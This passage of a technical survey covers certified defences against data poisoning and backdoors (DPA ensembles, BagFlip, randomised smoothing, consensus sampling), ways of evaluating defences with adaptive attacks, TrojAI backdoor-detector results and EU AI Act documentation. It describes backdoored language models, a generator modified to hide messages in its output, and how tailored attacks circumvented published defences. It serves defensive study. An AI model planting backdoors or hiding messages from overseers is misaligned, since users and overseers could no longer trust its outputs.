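*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) describes an ensemble of 500 copies of a language model with 1 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 100 examples of which software tool to call for a given request. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to make the ensemble call a different valid tool. The maximum is 250, so the members must have been nearly unanimous. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the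 model without fine-tuning. An answer took 150 seconds on one graphics card instead of 0.3, though running the members in parallel would remove most of the delay.

Longer text is harder to certify, because a changed token affects everything after it. When Ghitu and Wicker split a dataset of human preferences between answers into 20 parts, DPA guaranteed on average only about the first six tokens against one changed example, and less than one token against nine. Voting also helped against an attack far larger than any certificate covered, in which the attacker manipulated 10% of the preference data to plant references to topics such as Tesla. The attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model, but less than 6% of the time against every ensemble.

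### What the certificate leaves out

The proof assumes that the defender trained every member as described. Someone who alters the training code or the finished weights can change all the votes at once, and so can someone who plants a backdoor in a pretrained model from which all the members start. The 500 tool-calling models all started from the same pretrained model, so their certificate covers only the fine-tuning data.

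The guarantee also doesn't cover large-scale poisoning. Gu and colleagues' attack on handwritten digits worked when poisoned copies made up 10% of the training set, or about 6,000 images. Even with the training set split into 3,000 parts, no DPA certificate can exceed 1,500 images.

Sources disagree about whether such ensembles protect against backdoor triggers. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) says that they do if the trigger works only when the training data has been poisoned. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (2023) lists DPA as a defence against poisoning but not against backdoors.

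Both are reasonable, because a certificate applies to one exact input. Suppose a stop sign marked with a sticker gets 34 votes for "speed limit" and 16 for "stop". The certificate of 9 shows that an attack of up to nine inserted examples did not cause this answer. The sticker may still have fooled models trained on clean data, as an adversarial example does. A certificate for the unmarked sign does not apply to the marked one. To cover the trigger, the proof must also allow for changes to the input.

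### BagFlip

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022), in *BagFlip*, provide such a proof for limited changes. The attacker may alter up to *r* training examples and the input itself, with at most *s* changed features in each. A feature might be a black or white pixel, and a changed label also counts towards *s*. The method repeats these steps many times:

1. Draw a small random "bag" of training examples.
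2. Randomly change some of the features, and labels if necessary, in the bag. Randomly change features of the input too.
3. Train a model on the bag and record its answer for the input.

The ensemble returns the most common answer among its models. Training each model on a random bag of examples limits the effect of the poisoned data. If 60 of 60,000 examples are poisoned, a bag of 100 has a 90% chance of containing none of them. Randomly changing the inputs limits the effect of the trigger, because a clean input sometimes acquires the attacker's changes by chance and a triggered one sometimes loses them.

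To calculate the certificate, the defender asks how badly the attack could reduce the winner's share. The method sorts the possible random outcomes by how much less likely each becomes after tampering. It then assumes the worst, which is that the models give the winning answer mainly on outcomes that the attack makes rare. BagFlip's authors illustrate this with a small example, in which the winning class has a 95% share on untouched data:

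| Outcome | Probability before tampering | Probability after tampering | Worst case for the winning answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.1 | Always given |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | Always given |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | Given half the time |

Before tampering, the share is 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.95. Afterwards, it is at least 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.8. With two classes, a share above 0.5 wins, so the certificate covers this attack. The defender repeats the calculation for larger values of *r* to find the largest one the certificate covers.

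BagFlip's proof covers attackers who alter training examples, but not those who insert new ones. The *BadNets* attack added poisoned copies to the original dataset, so the proof doesn't cover it even when the trigger is a single pixel. A certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, because the defender estimates the winning label's share of the votes from a finite number of trained models.

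Earlier attempts gave weaker guarantees. *RAB* (2020) trains many classifiers on noisy versions of the whole training set, and its guarantee limits the total change across all the images. Levine and Feizi note that for a set of 13,007 digits, the largest reported certificate covered a total change equivalent to two pixels. Feature partition aggregation divides the features, rather than the examples, among the models, so it can cover poisoning, triggers and adversarial examples together if the attacker changes few features.

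### Randomised smoothing

When only the input is under attack, the defender can use randomised smoothing, which needs just one trained network and takes a vote among its answers to many noisy copies of the input. The defender adds noise to each pixel value from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the attacker changes the input slightly, the distribution of noisy copies also shifts only slightly, so most of the copies the network might see are about as likely as before.

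Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the answer cannot change as long as the attacker's total change stays below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The share *p* is a lower limit on how often the network gives the winning answer, and must exceed one half. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution.

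If σ is 0.5 and *p* is 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 1.28 and the certified radius *R* is 0.64. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, so an attacker who spread a change of size 0.64 evenly across them could alter each by about 3/255. The usual test attack alters each value by up to 8/255, for a total size of up to 1.74, so the certificate does not cover it. The certificate does not cover a sticker either, because turning even one black pixel white is a change of size 1.73.

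Certifying a large radius requires many noisy copies. If the network gives the same answer for every copy and the defender wants 99.9% confidence, then with σ at 0.5, 100 copies support a radius of 0.75, 1,000 copies support 1.23 and 10,000 copies support 1.60. *LipNeXt* (2026) describes the thousands to tens of thousands of runs needed per image as prohibitive. It also argues that the remaining chance of a false certificate, typically below 0.1%, is too high where a guarantee must be absolute.

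An ensemble can make the answers for noisy copies more consistent. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) smoothed the combined output of 3 to 10 networks. The average certified radius was 5–21% larger than the strongest member's on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In the example above, raising *p* from 0.90 to 0.95 would increase the radius from 0.64 to 0.82. But with ten members and 10,000 noisy copies, one picture requires 100,000 network runs.

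### Certifying several models together

Ensembles can also be certified against altered inputs without using random noise. In *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, Jonas and Evans (2020) studied averaging, majority voting and unanimity, which rejects an input unless all members agree.

If an ensemble answers only when all its members agree, a certificate for one member on a given input is enough to rule out a wrong answer, because an attacker cannot make that member answer wrongly. The attacker can still make the ensemble reject the input. For majority voting, certificates for more than half the members are enough, but Jonas and Evans found this test almost useless for large ensembles. The members may have different weaknesses that no single change to the input can exploit together, and certifying each member separately cannot detect this.

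Averaging the members' scores adds one linear layer, so the defender can treat the ensemble as a single network and test the members jointly with an existing certification method. A certificate for the average also rules out a unanimous wrong answer. If the correct class has a higher average score than a wrong class, at least one member must score the correct class higher, so the members cannot all choose that wrong class.

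Jonas and Evans trained each member of an ensemble to resist particular kinds of attack, such as attacks on even digits. On handwritten digits, they certified 72.7% of test images for a single robust model, 78.1% for two models averaged together and 85.6% for ten. The comparison does not show whether one network using as much computation as all ten would have done equally well. Their results cover only this simple dataset, and certifying larger networks takes much more work.

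### Consensus sampling

A vote works poorly for generated text or images, because two good models rarely produce exactly the same output. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, compare probabilities instead. The defender has *k* models and assumes that at least *s* of them are safe, without knowing which. For each prompt, the algorithm makes up to *R* attempts:

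1. Pick a model at random and let it generate an output *y*.
2. Calculate how likely each of the *k* models was to generate *y*.
3. Accept *y* with a probability equal to the average of the *s* smallest of these values divided by the average of all *k*.

If it accepts nothing in *R* attempts, it abstains. Here *R* is a number of attempts, not a radius.

Suppose *s* is 2 and three models give the same output probabilities of 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012. The two smallest average 0.009 and all three average 0.010, so the algorithm accepts the output 90% of the time. If an output contains a hidden message from one model, that model might give it a probability of 0.3 while the other two each give it one in a million. The algorithm then accepts the output about once in 100,000 times.

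Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most *R* times the average for the *s* safest models. In any one attempt, the chance of returning *y* is exactly the average of the *s* smallest probabilities that the models assign to *y*. This cannot exceed the average probability that the *s* safest models assign to *y*, and summing over all unsafe outputs and all *R* attempts gives the bound. The defender does not have to define "unsafe", because the proof holds for any set of outputs.

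An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than *k* − *s* models to defeat this guarantee. The guarantee is weak against jailbreaks, since one prompt often works on many models. It is also weak if the members share a poisoned base model, because there may then be no safe members.

The algorithm abstains when the safe models rarely give similar probabilities to the same outputs. Their overlap is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the smallest probability that any safe model assigns. If a majority of the models are safe and their overlap is Δ, the chance of abstaining is at most

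$$\left(1 - \frac{\Delta}{s}\right)^R$$

With two safe models out of three and an overlap of 0.2, this is 35% for 10 attempts and 4% for 30. More attempts also weaken the safety bound. If each safe model has a one-in-a-million chance of an unsafe output, the bound is 10 in a million after 10 attempts and 30 in a million after 30.

Kalai and colleagues ran a small test with three sources of images. Two were the same safe image generator, and the third was a version of it modified to hide a 20-digit number in its pictures. Picking a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no such pictures for 30 prompts. It abstained on 37% of the prompts when allowed one attempt and on none when allowed four. Because the safe sources were identical, their output distributions overlapped completely, which would not be true of independently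 developed models.

Low overlap is the main obstacle for language models. Even harmless models may overlap very little, and the overlap can shrink exponentially with the length of the text, so the algorithm would nearly always abstain on a long answer. Kalai and colleagues expect the algorithm to work better for yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified outputs such as chemical formulas.

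## Testing whether a mitigation works

Few defences come with a formal guarantee, so developers usually have to test them. Passing random tests is weak evidence of security, because an attacker searches for the rare inputs on which a model fails. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker who can follow the model's gradients may find it quickly.

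### The test procedure

A sound test has five steps:

1. Fix the threat model before running any attack.
2. Test the exact model that will go into use, with its pruning, compression, input filters and alarm thresholds in place.
3. Run standard attacks.
4. Design an attack against the defence itself.
5. Repeat the tests after every change to the weights.

Nobody can test a claim that a model is robust without a threat model. If the claim covers changes of up to 8/255, a sticker that fools the model doesn't refute it, though it may show that the claim has little practical value. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a value secret only if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can work it out by querying the model. Fresh random noise for each input meets both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every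 output fails the second, because an attacker can find the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

Standard attacks need suitable settings. PGD, for example, can stall if its steps are too large or too small. AutoAttack avoids this with a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) compared this version to PGD with momentum at seven fixed step sizes. The self-adjusting attack reached a higher loss for every number of steps and almost always reduced the model's accuracy further.

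For a backdoor defence, the standard attacks are known poisoning methods with different kinds of trigger. The attack in step 4 is a backdoor built to survive the particular repair or inspection being tested, like the pruning-aware backdoors in the fine-pruning experiments.

Step 5 is necessary because fine-tuning, merging, pruning and quantisation each produce a model that nobody has tested. The language models that became harmful only after pruning would have passed a test of their original weights.

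### Designing an attack against the defence

The tester first asks why existing attacks fail. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on making gradients useless to an attacker. New attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly.

Some of these defences pass the input through a step that has no useful gradient. A filter might round each pixel value to one of eight levels, so that a tiny change to the input usually has no effect on the output. The attacker runs the real filter *g* when computing the model's answer, but treats it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient:

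$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\,\big|_{z=g(x)}$$

Here *f* is the classifier. The approximation is often good enough because the filtered picture closely resembles the original.

If a defence is random, the attacker averages gradients over many runs, as in the attack on stochastic activation pruning. If a defence repeats a computation so often that the gradient becomes tiny or enormous, the attacker can rewrite the input in variables that make the repeated computation unnecessary.

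### What happened to 13 published defences

Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 defences from three leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and reported on all of them whatever the outcome. Nearly all the inventors had tested their defences with adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues' new attacks circumvented all 13, including the three ensembles described earlier. The inventors of 12 confirmed the results. The table shows accuracy under attack for five of the defences on CIFAR-10, with the images changed by up to about 8/255.

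| Defence | Problem with the earlier attack | Earlier accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | It relied on gradients that held only over tiny distances | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy | Its loss did not suit the way the model chooses a class | 24% | Below 0.5% |
| ME-Net, without adversarial training | It did not average over the defence's random choices | 35% | 15% |
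| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training | Its loss rewarded changes that did not help the attack | 30% | 11% |
| Mixup Inference | It averaged failed attacks instead of gradients | About 57% | 43.9% |

The asymmetrical defence has a separate detector for each class. When the classifier labels an input "truck", only the truck detector's score determines whether the defence accepts it. The inventors' attack tried to raise the detector scores for all the wrong classes at once, so it spent much of the permitted change to the input on detectors that did not affect the outcome. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong class, made the classifier predict it and then raised only that class's detector score. They repeated this for every wrong class and kept the best result.

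Another team tested its defence with PGD but deliberately left out the standard step of taking the gradient's sign. The attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with one loss function and over 32% of the time with another, although the two normally give results within a few percentage points of each other.

Some defenses were designed on the mistaken assumption that all adversarial examples share the properties of those made by standard attacks. The Odds Are Odd flags inputs whose scores change unusually when the defender adds noise, and it reported a detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues altered images until their class scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. Once they also accounted for the noise, the attack always fooled the classifier and the detector caught none of the altered images.

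Adding a defence to adversarial training can make a model weaker. ME-Net with adversarial training was 32% accurate under the new attack, while the same network design scored over 40% with adversarial training alone. This is probably because the attack used during training was too weak to find the most damaging changes to the inputs.

The Mixup figure is close to the 42.5% that the same adversarially trained model scored without the defence, so the model was robust but the defence added almost nothing.

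Running all 13 new attacks on the next defence wouldn't be an adequate test. Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that blocks it. AutoAttack had been tried on four of the same defences and only partly succeeded against two that the tailored attacks broke completely. It also can't be applied directly to many defences that flag suspicious inputs.

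The meaning of "adaptive" in a test report also needs checking. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) discusses Sabre, a defence whose inventors used the word to mean choosing the most suitable existing attack for each input. They considered attacks designed specifically against Sabre outside the scope of their paper.

A tester can check whether giving an attack more computation lowers accuracy further. For the asymmetrical defence, doubling the number of steps to 200 and using ten random starts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. This suggests that the attack had reached its limit, but no test can prove that a better attack doesn't exist.

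### Signs of a misleading result

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five results that suggest an attack is not working properly:

- **Accuracy does not fall as the permitted change grows.** A larger limit allows every change that a smaller one does, and many more.
- **An attack with no limit sometimes fails.** Such an attacker could simply replace the picture with one from another class.
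- **Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks.** An attacker with the weights can do everything that one without them can, so the gradients are probably misleading.
- **One-step attacks beat attacks with many steps.** The longer attack has probably become stuck.
- **Random changes find adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.** A directed search should do better than guessing.

A large finite limit on the change can also expose a problem. If an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, they can turn every picture into the same grey square. A classifier with ten equally common classes then can't be right more than 10% of the time. One of the 13 defences had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at this limit. Its inventors had cited a graph of these results as evidence that their gradients were sound, because accuracy fell as the limit grew.

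Random changes to the pictures exposed a different fault in a defence based on generative models. A few thousand random attempts per picture lowered its accuracy on handwritten digits to below 50%. The defence's own randomness made it misclassify even an unaltered digit 5–10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same picture repeatedly until it was misclassified.

A defence can show none of the five signs and still be vulnerable. Popovic and colleagues tested Parametric Noise Injection, which showed none of them, and found it vulnerable to an attack that averaged gradients over its random noise. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes another problem that the signs don't cover. One part of the attacker's loss can dominate the rest and push the attack in a poor direction, even though the gradients are correct.

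Black-box attacks are useful tests even when the threat model gives the attacker the weights. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested nine defences against black-box attackers. These attackers query the defended model to label training data, train a substitute model on those labels and attack the substitute. Seven defences improved security by less than 25% over an undefended network.

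Mahmood and colleagues argue that white-box robustness does not guarantee black-box robustness, while Carlini and colleagues write that it does. They disagree mostly about what counts as a white-box test. A complete white-box test would include every black-box attack, but many published tests use only gradient-based attacks.

### Overfitting and transfer in backdoor detection

A detector can also do well in a test because its developers tuned it to similar models. Reese and colleagues took detectors from three TrojAI image-classification rounds and tested them on the models from all three rounds. One team's detectors did well on the round 3 models they were built for, but poorly on those from rounds 2 and 4. Another team's detectors handled models from other rounds better as the programme went on.

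For round 4, the testers also compared scores on the training models, the test models and the held-back models. Detectors often did better on the training models, a sign of some overfitting. They did not do much better on the test models than on the held-back ones, so the teams had apparently not learned the test set by submitting repeatedly. Three early submissions from one team scored very well on the training models but poorly on the other two sets. The team's next submission did worse on the training models but better on the others, and reached the target for the round.

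A buyer should therefore ask how a detector performs on models from another source, with triggers that its developers did not use for tuning.

### Combining detectors

If detectors make different mistakes, combining their outputs should help. The TrojAI testers tried a linear rule, which adds up weighted outputs, and a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier. They fitted both to the detectors' outputs on the test models, so the fair comparison is on the held-back models. The table gives the cross-entropy on those models, where lower is better and always answering 0.5 scores 0.69.

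| Round | Task | Best single detector | Linear rule | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Image classification | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.258 |
| 2 | Image classification | 0.383 | 0.716 | 0.414 |
| 3 | Image classification | 0.293 | 0.171 | 0.232 |
| 4 | Image classification | 0.318 | 0.247 | 0.259 |
| 5 | Classifying reviews | 0.241 | 0.152 | 0.179 |
| 6 | Classifying reviews | 0.296 | 0.343 | 0.337 |
| 7 | Finding names in text | 0.322 | 0.221 | 0.188 |
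| 8 | Question answering | 0.399 | 0.483 | 0.701 |
| 9 | Several language tasks | 0.391 | 0.487 | 0.605 |

A combination of detectors beat the best single detector in five of the nine rounds, but in two rounds one of the combinations did worse than always answering 0.5. Reese and colleagues count round 6 as a success for the combinations, although their figures show that the best single detector won. They suspect overfitting, made worse by detectors that share errors. The average correlation between detectors' outputs ranged from 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the round and set of models.

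A separate experiment with random forests on rounds 3 and 6 worked better. In round 3, a forest using all 17 eligible detectors scored 0.148 (lower is better), and one using five scored 0.149. Forests limited to one team's detectors scored between 0.233 and 0.380. In round 6, a forest using all seven detectors scored 0.203, compared with 0.296 for the best single detector. Combining detectors from different teams seems to help more than combining several versions of the same detector, but the evidence covers only two rounds. Fitting any such combination also requires models that the defender already knows to be clean or poisoned.

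### Backdoors that work only some of the time

An attacker who can try repeatedly may be satisfied with a backdoor that often fails. TrojAI's official test sets excluded models with such backdoors, so Reese and colleagues ran existing detectors on some of the excluded models.

The question-answering round used an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure the backdoor's success. The official poisoned models scored above 0.75, while those with weaker backdoors mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The detectors did almost as well on the weaker backdoors as on the official ones, with a median fall in AUC of less than 0.05.

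In tests on large language models, four detectors had an AUC of 1.0 on official models whose triggers all worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, their results varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but a perfect score on strong backdoors doesn't guarantee that a detector will find weaker ones.

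### How many alarms are right

About half of TrojAI's models had backdoors, but the share among models that a company downloads is probably much smaller. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 models have a backdoor, and that a detector catches 88% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. The expected numbers are:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 8.8 | 1.2 | 10 |
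| Clean | 19.8 | 970.2 | 990 |
| All models | 28.6 | 971.4 | 1,000 |

A detector that catches 88% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones would flag about 29 of 1,000 models if 10 had backdoors. Only about 9 of those alarms, or 31%, would be right, and about one backdoored model would pass. If half the models had backdoors, about 98% of the detector's alarms would be right.

A second detector could check the flagged models. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, about 95% of the models flagged by both would have backdoors. But if it repeated half of the first detector's false alarms, only 44% would. In either case, requiring both detectors to flag a model would raise the expected number of missed backdoors from 1.2 to 2.3.

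Different detectors can raise false alarms on the same clean models. In most of the TrojAI rounds that the testers checked for this, at least half of the teams' best detectors misjudged the same 4–14% of the clean models. Natural backdoors may be one cause. A company should therefore choose a second check that works differently from the first, such as testing a candidate trigger by hand.

### What small samples can show

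The 2% false-alarm rate in this example would itself take many tests to establish. Suppose a detector raises no false alarms on six clean models. If its true false-alarm rate is *q*, the chance of this result is $(1-q)^6$. Setting the chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at the usual one-sided 95% level:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/6} = 0.39$$

The detector might flag 39% of clean models. Showing a false-alarm rate below 2% would require testing 149 clean models without a false alarm.

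The same reasoning applies to successes. If a method detects 14 backdoors out of 14, its true detection rate could be as low as $0.05^{1/14}$, or 81%. This lower limit assumes that the 14 cases are independent and come from the kind of models the inspector will meet. Khilar's 14 backdoors shared six trigger phrases, and if only the phrases count as independent cases, the limit falls to 61%.

### Testing a repair

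Tests of a repair need clean models as controls. Applying the repair to a clean model shows how much damage it does when there is no backdoor to remove. This damage can be severe, as it was with simple pruning in TrojAI's image round. Clean models also show how many errors the trigger causes just by covering part of the input.

The backdoored test models should include several kinds of trigger, such as small patches, patterns blended into the whole image and changes of style. For language models, the triggers should include fixed phrases and topics, and the responses they produce should include both fixed and variable ones. A repair can do well on one kind of backdoor and fail on another, as SEAM did when an attacker trained the network to represent images with and without the trigger alike. The tests should also vary the number of poisoned examples, since several repairs work less well when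 the attacker used few.

A backdoor may return even if the attack success rate is low immediately after the repair. To check for this, the tester fine-tunes copies of the repaired model and a clean control model on the same new data. One run should use clean data, to imitate normal maintenance, and another should include a few examples with the trigger and the attacker's label. If the backdoor returns only in the repaired model, the repair left part of it behind. If the control learns it too, the new examples were enough to plant a backdoor on their own, and the tester should repeat the run with fewer. Min and colleagues used this comparison to show that several apparently successful repairs had left traces of the backdoor.

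### Testing when no trigger is known

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate of a suspected backdoor. They can still test the repair method on other models:

1. Take clean models of the same design and plant backdoors of several kinds in copies of them.
2. Choose the repair's settings using some of these kinds, and keep the others for the final test.
3. Repair the remaining models without changing the settings, then measure the attack success rate and clean accuracy.
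4. Apply the same procedure to the suspect model.

Ideally, someone other than the defender plants the backdoors for the final test and reveals the triggers only after the repair. If the repair brings the attack success rate below 5% in 18 of 20 such models, the true share for these kinds of backdoor could still be as low as 72%, by the same one-sided 95% standard. The test also doesn't measure how well the repair works against other kinds of backdoor.

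A tester can plant a backdoor in the suspect model and see whether the mitigation removes it. This is a weaker check, because the attacker's backdoor can survive even when the planted one is removed, as happened in the poisoned search model.

The defender can also search the suspect model for triggers before and after the repair. If a candidate trigger found beforehand still works afterwards, the repair has failed against that trigger. If a new search finds nothing, the repair may have removed the backdoor or only made it harder for that search to find, so the defender should try at least one search that makes different assumptions. The defender should also compare the two versions on ordinary inputs, class by class or task by task, because an average can hide serious damage to a single class or task.

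## Documenting a mitigation and its limits

A buyer or an auditor can use test results only if they know which model was tested and what the testers tried and left out. EU law will soon require some companies to keep this information, and several voluntary standards cover parts of it. Neither the law nor the main European standard specifies how to record pruning, an ensemble or a model inspection, so developers have to devise their own format.

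### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's cybersecurity rules apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or serves a sensitive purpose in an area such as education, employment or law enforcement (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*). Article 15 requires these systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it throughout their lifecycle.

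Article 15(5) deals with deliberate attacks. A provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name, must include measures "where appropriate" against:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which means tampering with pretrained components used in training
- adversarial examples
- attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

A backdoor can enter through poisoned data or a poisoned component, so inspection and sanitisation may both be relevant. But the article does not name a specific method, and the words "where appropriate" leave the choice to the provider, who should be able to justify it.

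Nolte and colleagues point out that "robustness" in Article 15 of the Act concerns accidental errors and faults, while resistance to adversarial examples, which researchers call adversarial robustness, comes closer to the Act's "cybersecurity". A developer who files attack tests only under robustness may therefore leave a gap in the cybersecurity documentation.

Annex IV lists what the technical documentation must contain. For a security measure, the most relevant items are:

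- the origin of the training data
- any pretrained components and how the provider changed them
- the test procedures, test data and metrics
- test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
- the cybersecurity measures in place
- changes to the system over its lifecycle.

The annex gives no detail about the cybersecurity measures, but Article 11 requires documentation that demonstrates compliance. An entry such as "fine-pruning applied" would demonstrate very little. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the European Commission has to produce.

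A provider that buys a model may not have all this information. Under Article 25(4), the provider and the supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. This requirement does not apply to suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A company that downloads a free image classifier may therefore have to record that the origin of the classifier's training data is unknown.

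### Controls outside the model

Article 15 applies to AI systems, while most research on defences concerns models. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), a report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, concludes that the article's cybersecurity requirement applies to the system as a whole. A provider may therefore be able to make up for weak defences in the model with controls elsewhere in the system. The report analyses the Commission's original proposal for the Act, not the final law.

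Suppose a recycling plant uses an image classifier to keep batteries out of its plastic waste, where they could start a fire. A metal detector on the plastics line catches 95% of the batteries there. Even if a backdoor made the classifier label every battery carrying the trigger mark as plastic, only 5% of them would get past the detector. This protection doesn't depend on finding the backdoor, so the documentation should include the detector and its test results.

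Such a control is not always available. A system that assesses job applications has no equivalent of a metal detector, and a human reviewer who usually accepts its recommendations may add little protection. The Joint Research Centre warns that some high-risk systems based on new AI techniques may be unable to meet the requirement.

### When the rules apply

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive areas such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are part of regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, the amendment's official text, attributes the postponement to delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities.

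A system on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The amendment does not mention pruning or fine-tuning. Providers who repair an older model should record why they consider the change minor, if they do, since a significant change would bring the whole system under the rules.

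The amendment also links the Act to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. A high-risk system that falls under both laws counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act. One condition is that the product's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires, so the provider still needs evidence.

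Separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 55 imposes a cybersecurity duty on providers of the most capable of these models, those with "systemic risk".

### Standards and catalogues

If a provider follows a harmonised standard, its system is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, but only after the EU publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated on 21 October 2026, only one harmonised standard for the Act had appeared by then. It covers quality management, and the others were still in development. The planned cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, therefore could not yet provide this presumption.

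ISO/IEC 27090 is international guidance on security threats to AI systems. Following it would not by itself create the presumption either. ISO's public catalogue lists its current stage. Drafts can change, so a developer who cites it or prEN 18282 should give the date and version.

The table compares the Act with four other documents that developers may cite.

| Document | Binding? | Relevant methods it names | Evidence it requires |
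|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(5) and Annex IV | Yes, for high-risk systems once the rules apply | None | Test procedures, metrics, signed reports and a description of security measures |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | No, unless a contract or law makes it so | None | An audit trail, data sources, file hashes and security tests |
| ETSI TR 104 222 | No | Ensembles, reducing neurons and backdoor detection | None |
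| BSI AIC4 | No | None in the BSI's public description | An audit report that covers the form, extent and limits of robustness |
| MITRE ATLAS | No | Ensembles and tests for backdoor triggers | None |

*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), or EN 304 223, is a European standard that sets basic security requirements for AI. ETSI, a European standards organisation, adopted it in December 2025, and national standards bodies had to withdraw any conflicting standards by 30 September 2026. It is not one of the AI Act's harmonised standards, and the Estonian standards body's entry for it lists no associated directive or regulation.

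In EN 304 223, ETSI (2025) uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Developers shall keep an audit trail for models and datasets, test everything they release and rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use. They should use independent security testers. An operator that chooses a poorly documented model shall justify the choice in writing, assess the risks and share this documentation with users. The standard defines "sanitisation" as cleaning data and inputs, so a developer who repairs a model by changing its weights should not cite the sanitisation requirement for that repair.

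ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024), or TR 104 222, surveys research. It cites the papers on fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse, and divides defences into those that change the model, such as reducing the number of neurons, and those that don't, such as combining the model with others in an ensemble. It assesses defences by their accuracy, overhead and robustness. A developer can use it to find methods, but stating that a method is "in line with TR 104 222" doesn't show that it worked, because the report sets no requirements.

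Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published the *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021) for auditors of AI cloud services. On its page *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, the BSI says that providers must analyse the effects of poor robustness and take measures to improve it. Customers should be able to learn from the audit report what kind of robustness the service has, how far the provider ensures it and what its limits are.

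The BSI does not choose the auditors or check their reports, and it says that how far auditors can assess robustness is an open question. There is no AIC4 certificate, and the BSI has decided not to update the catalogue while international work on test criteria continues. It has since issued catalogues for AI in finance and public administration, according to the security company usd AG's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues*.

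MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and ways to counter them, from the US non-profit MITRE. In 2025 its mitigations included ensembles, the removal of poisoned training data and the validation of models, including tests for backdoor triggers. None was specifically about pruning. ETSI refers readers to these mitigations under several principles in EN 304 223. An ATLAS entry gives a measure a common name, but the entry on ensembles is not evidence that a particular ensemble can withstand an adaptive attack.

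### The fields of a record

The following fields cover the legal and technical information that a reader needs to judge a mitigation.

The record needs the model's version and a cryptographic hash of the model file, which is a short string that a program calculates from the file. Any change to the file produces a different hash, so the reader can check whether the model in use is the one the developer tested. A matching hash does not show that the model is safe. A repair creates a new model, so the record needs a hash from before the repair and another from after it.

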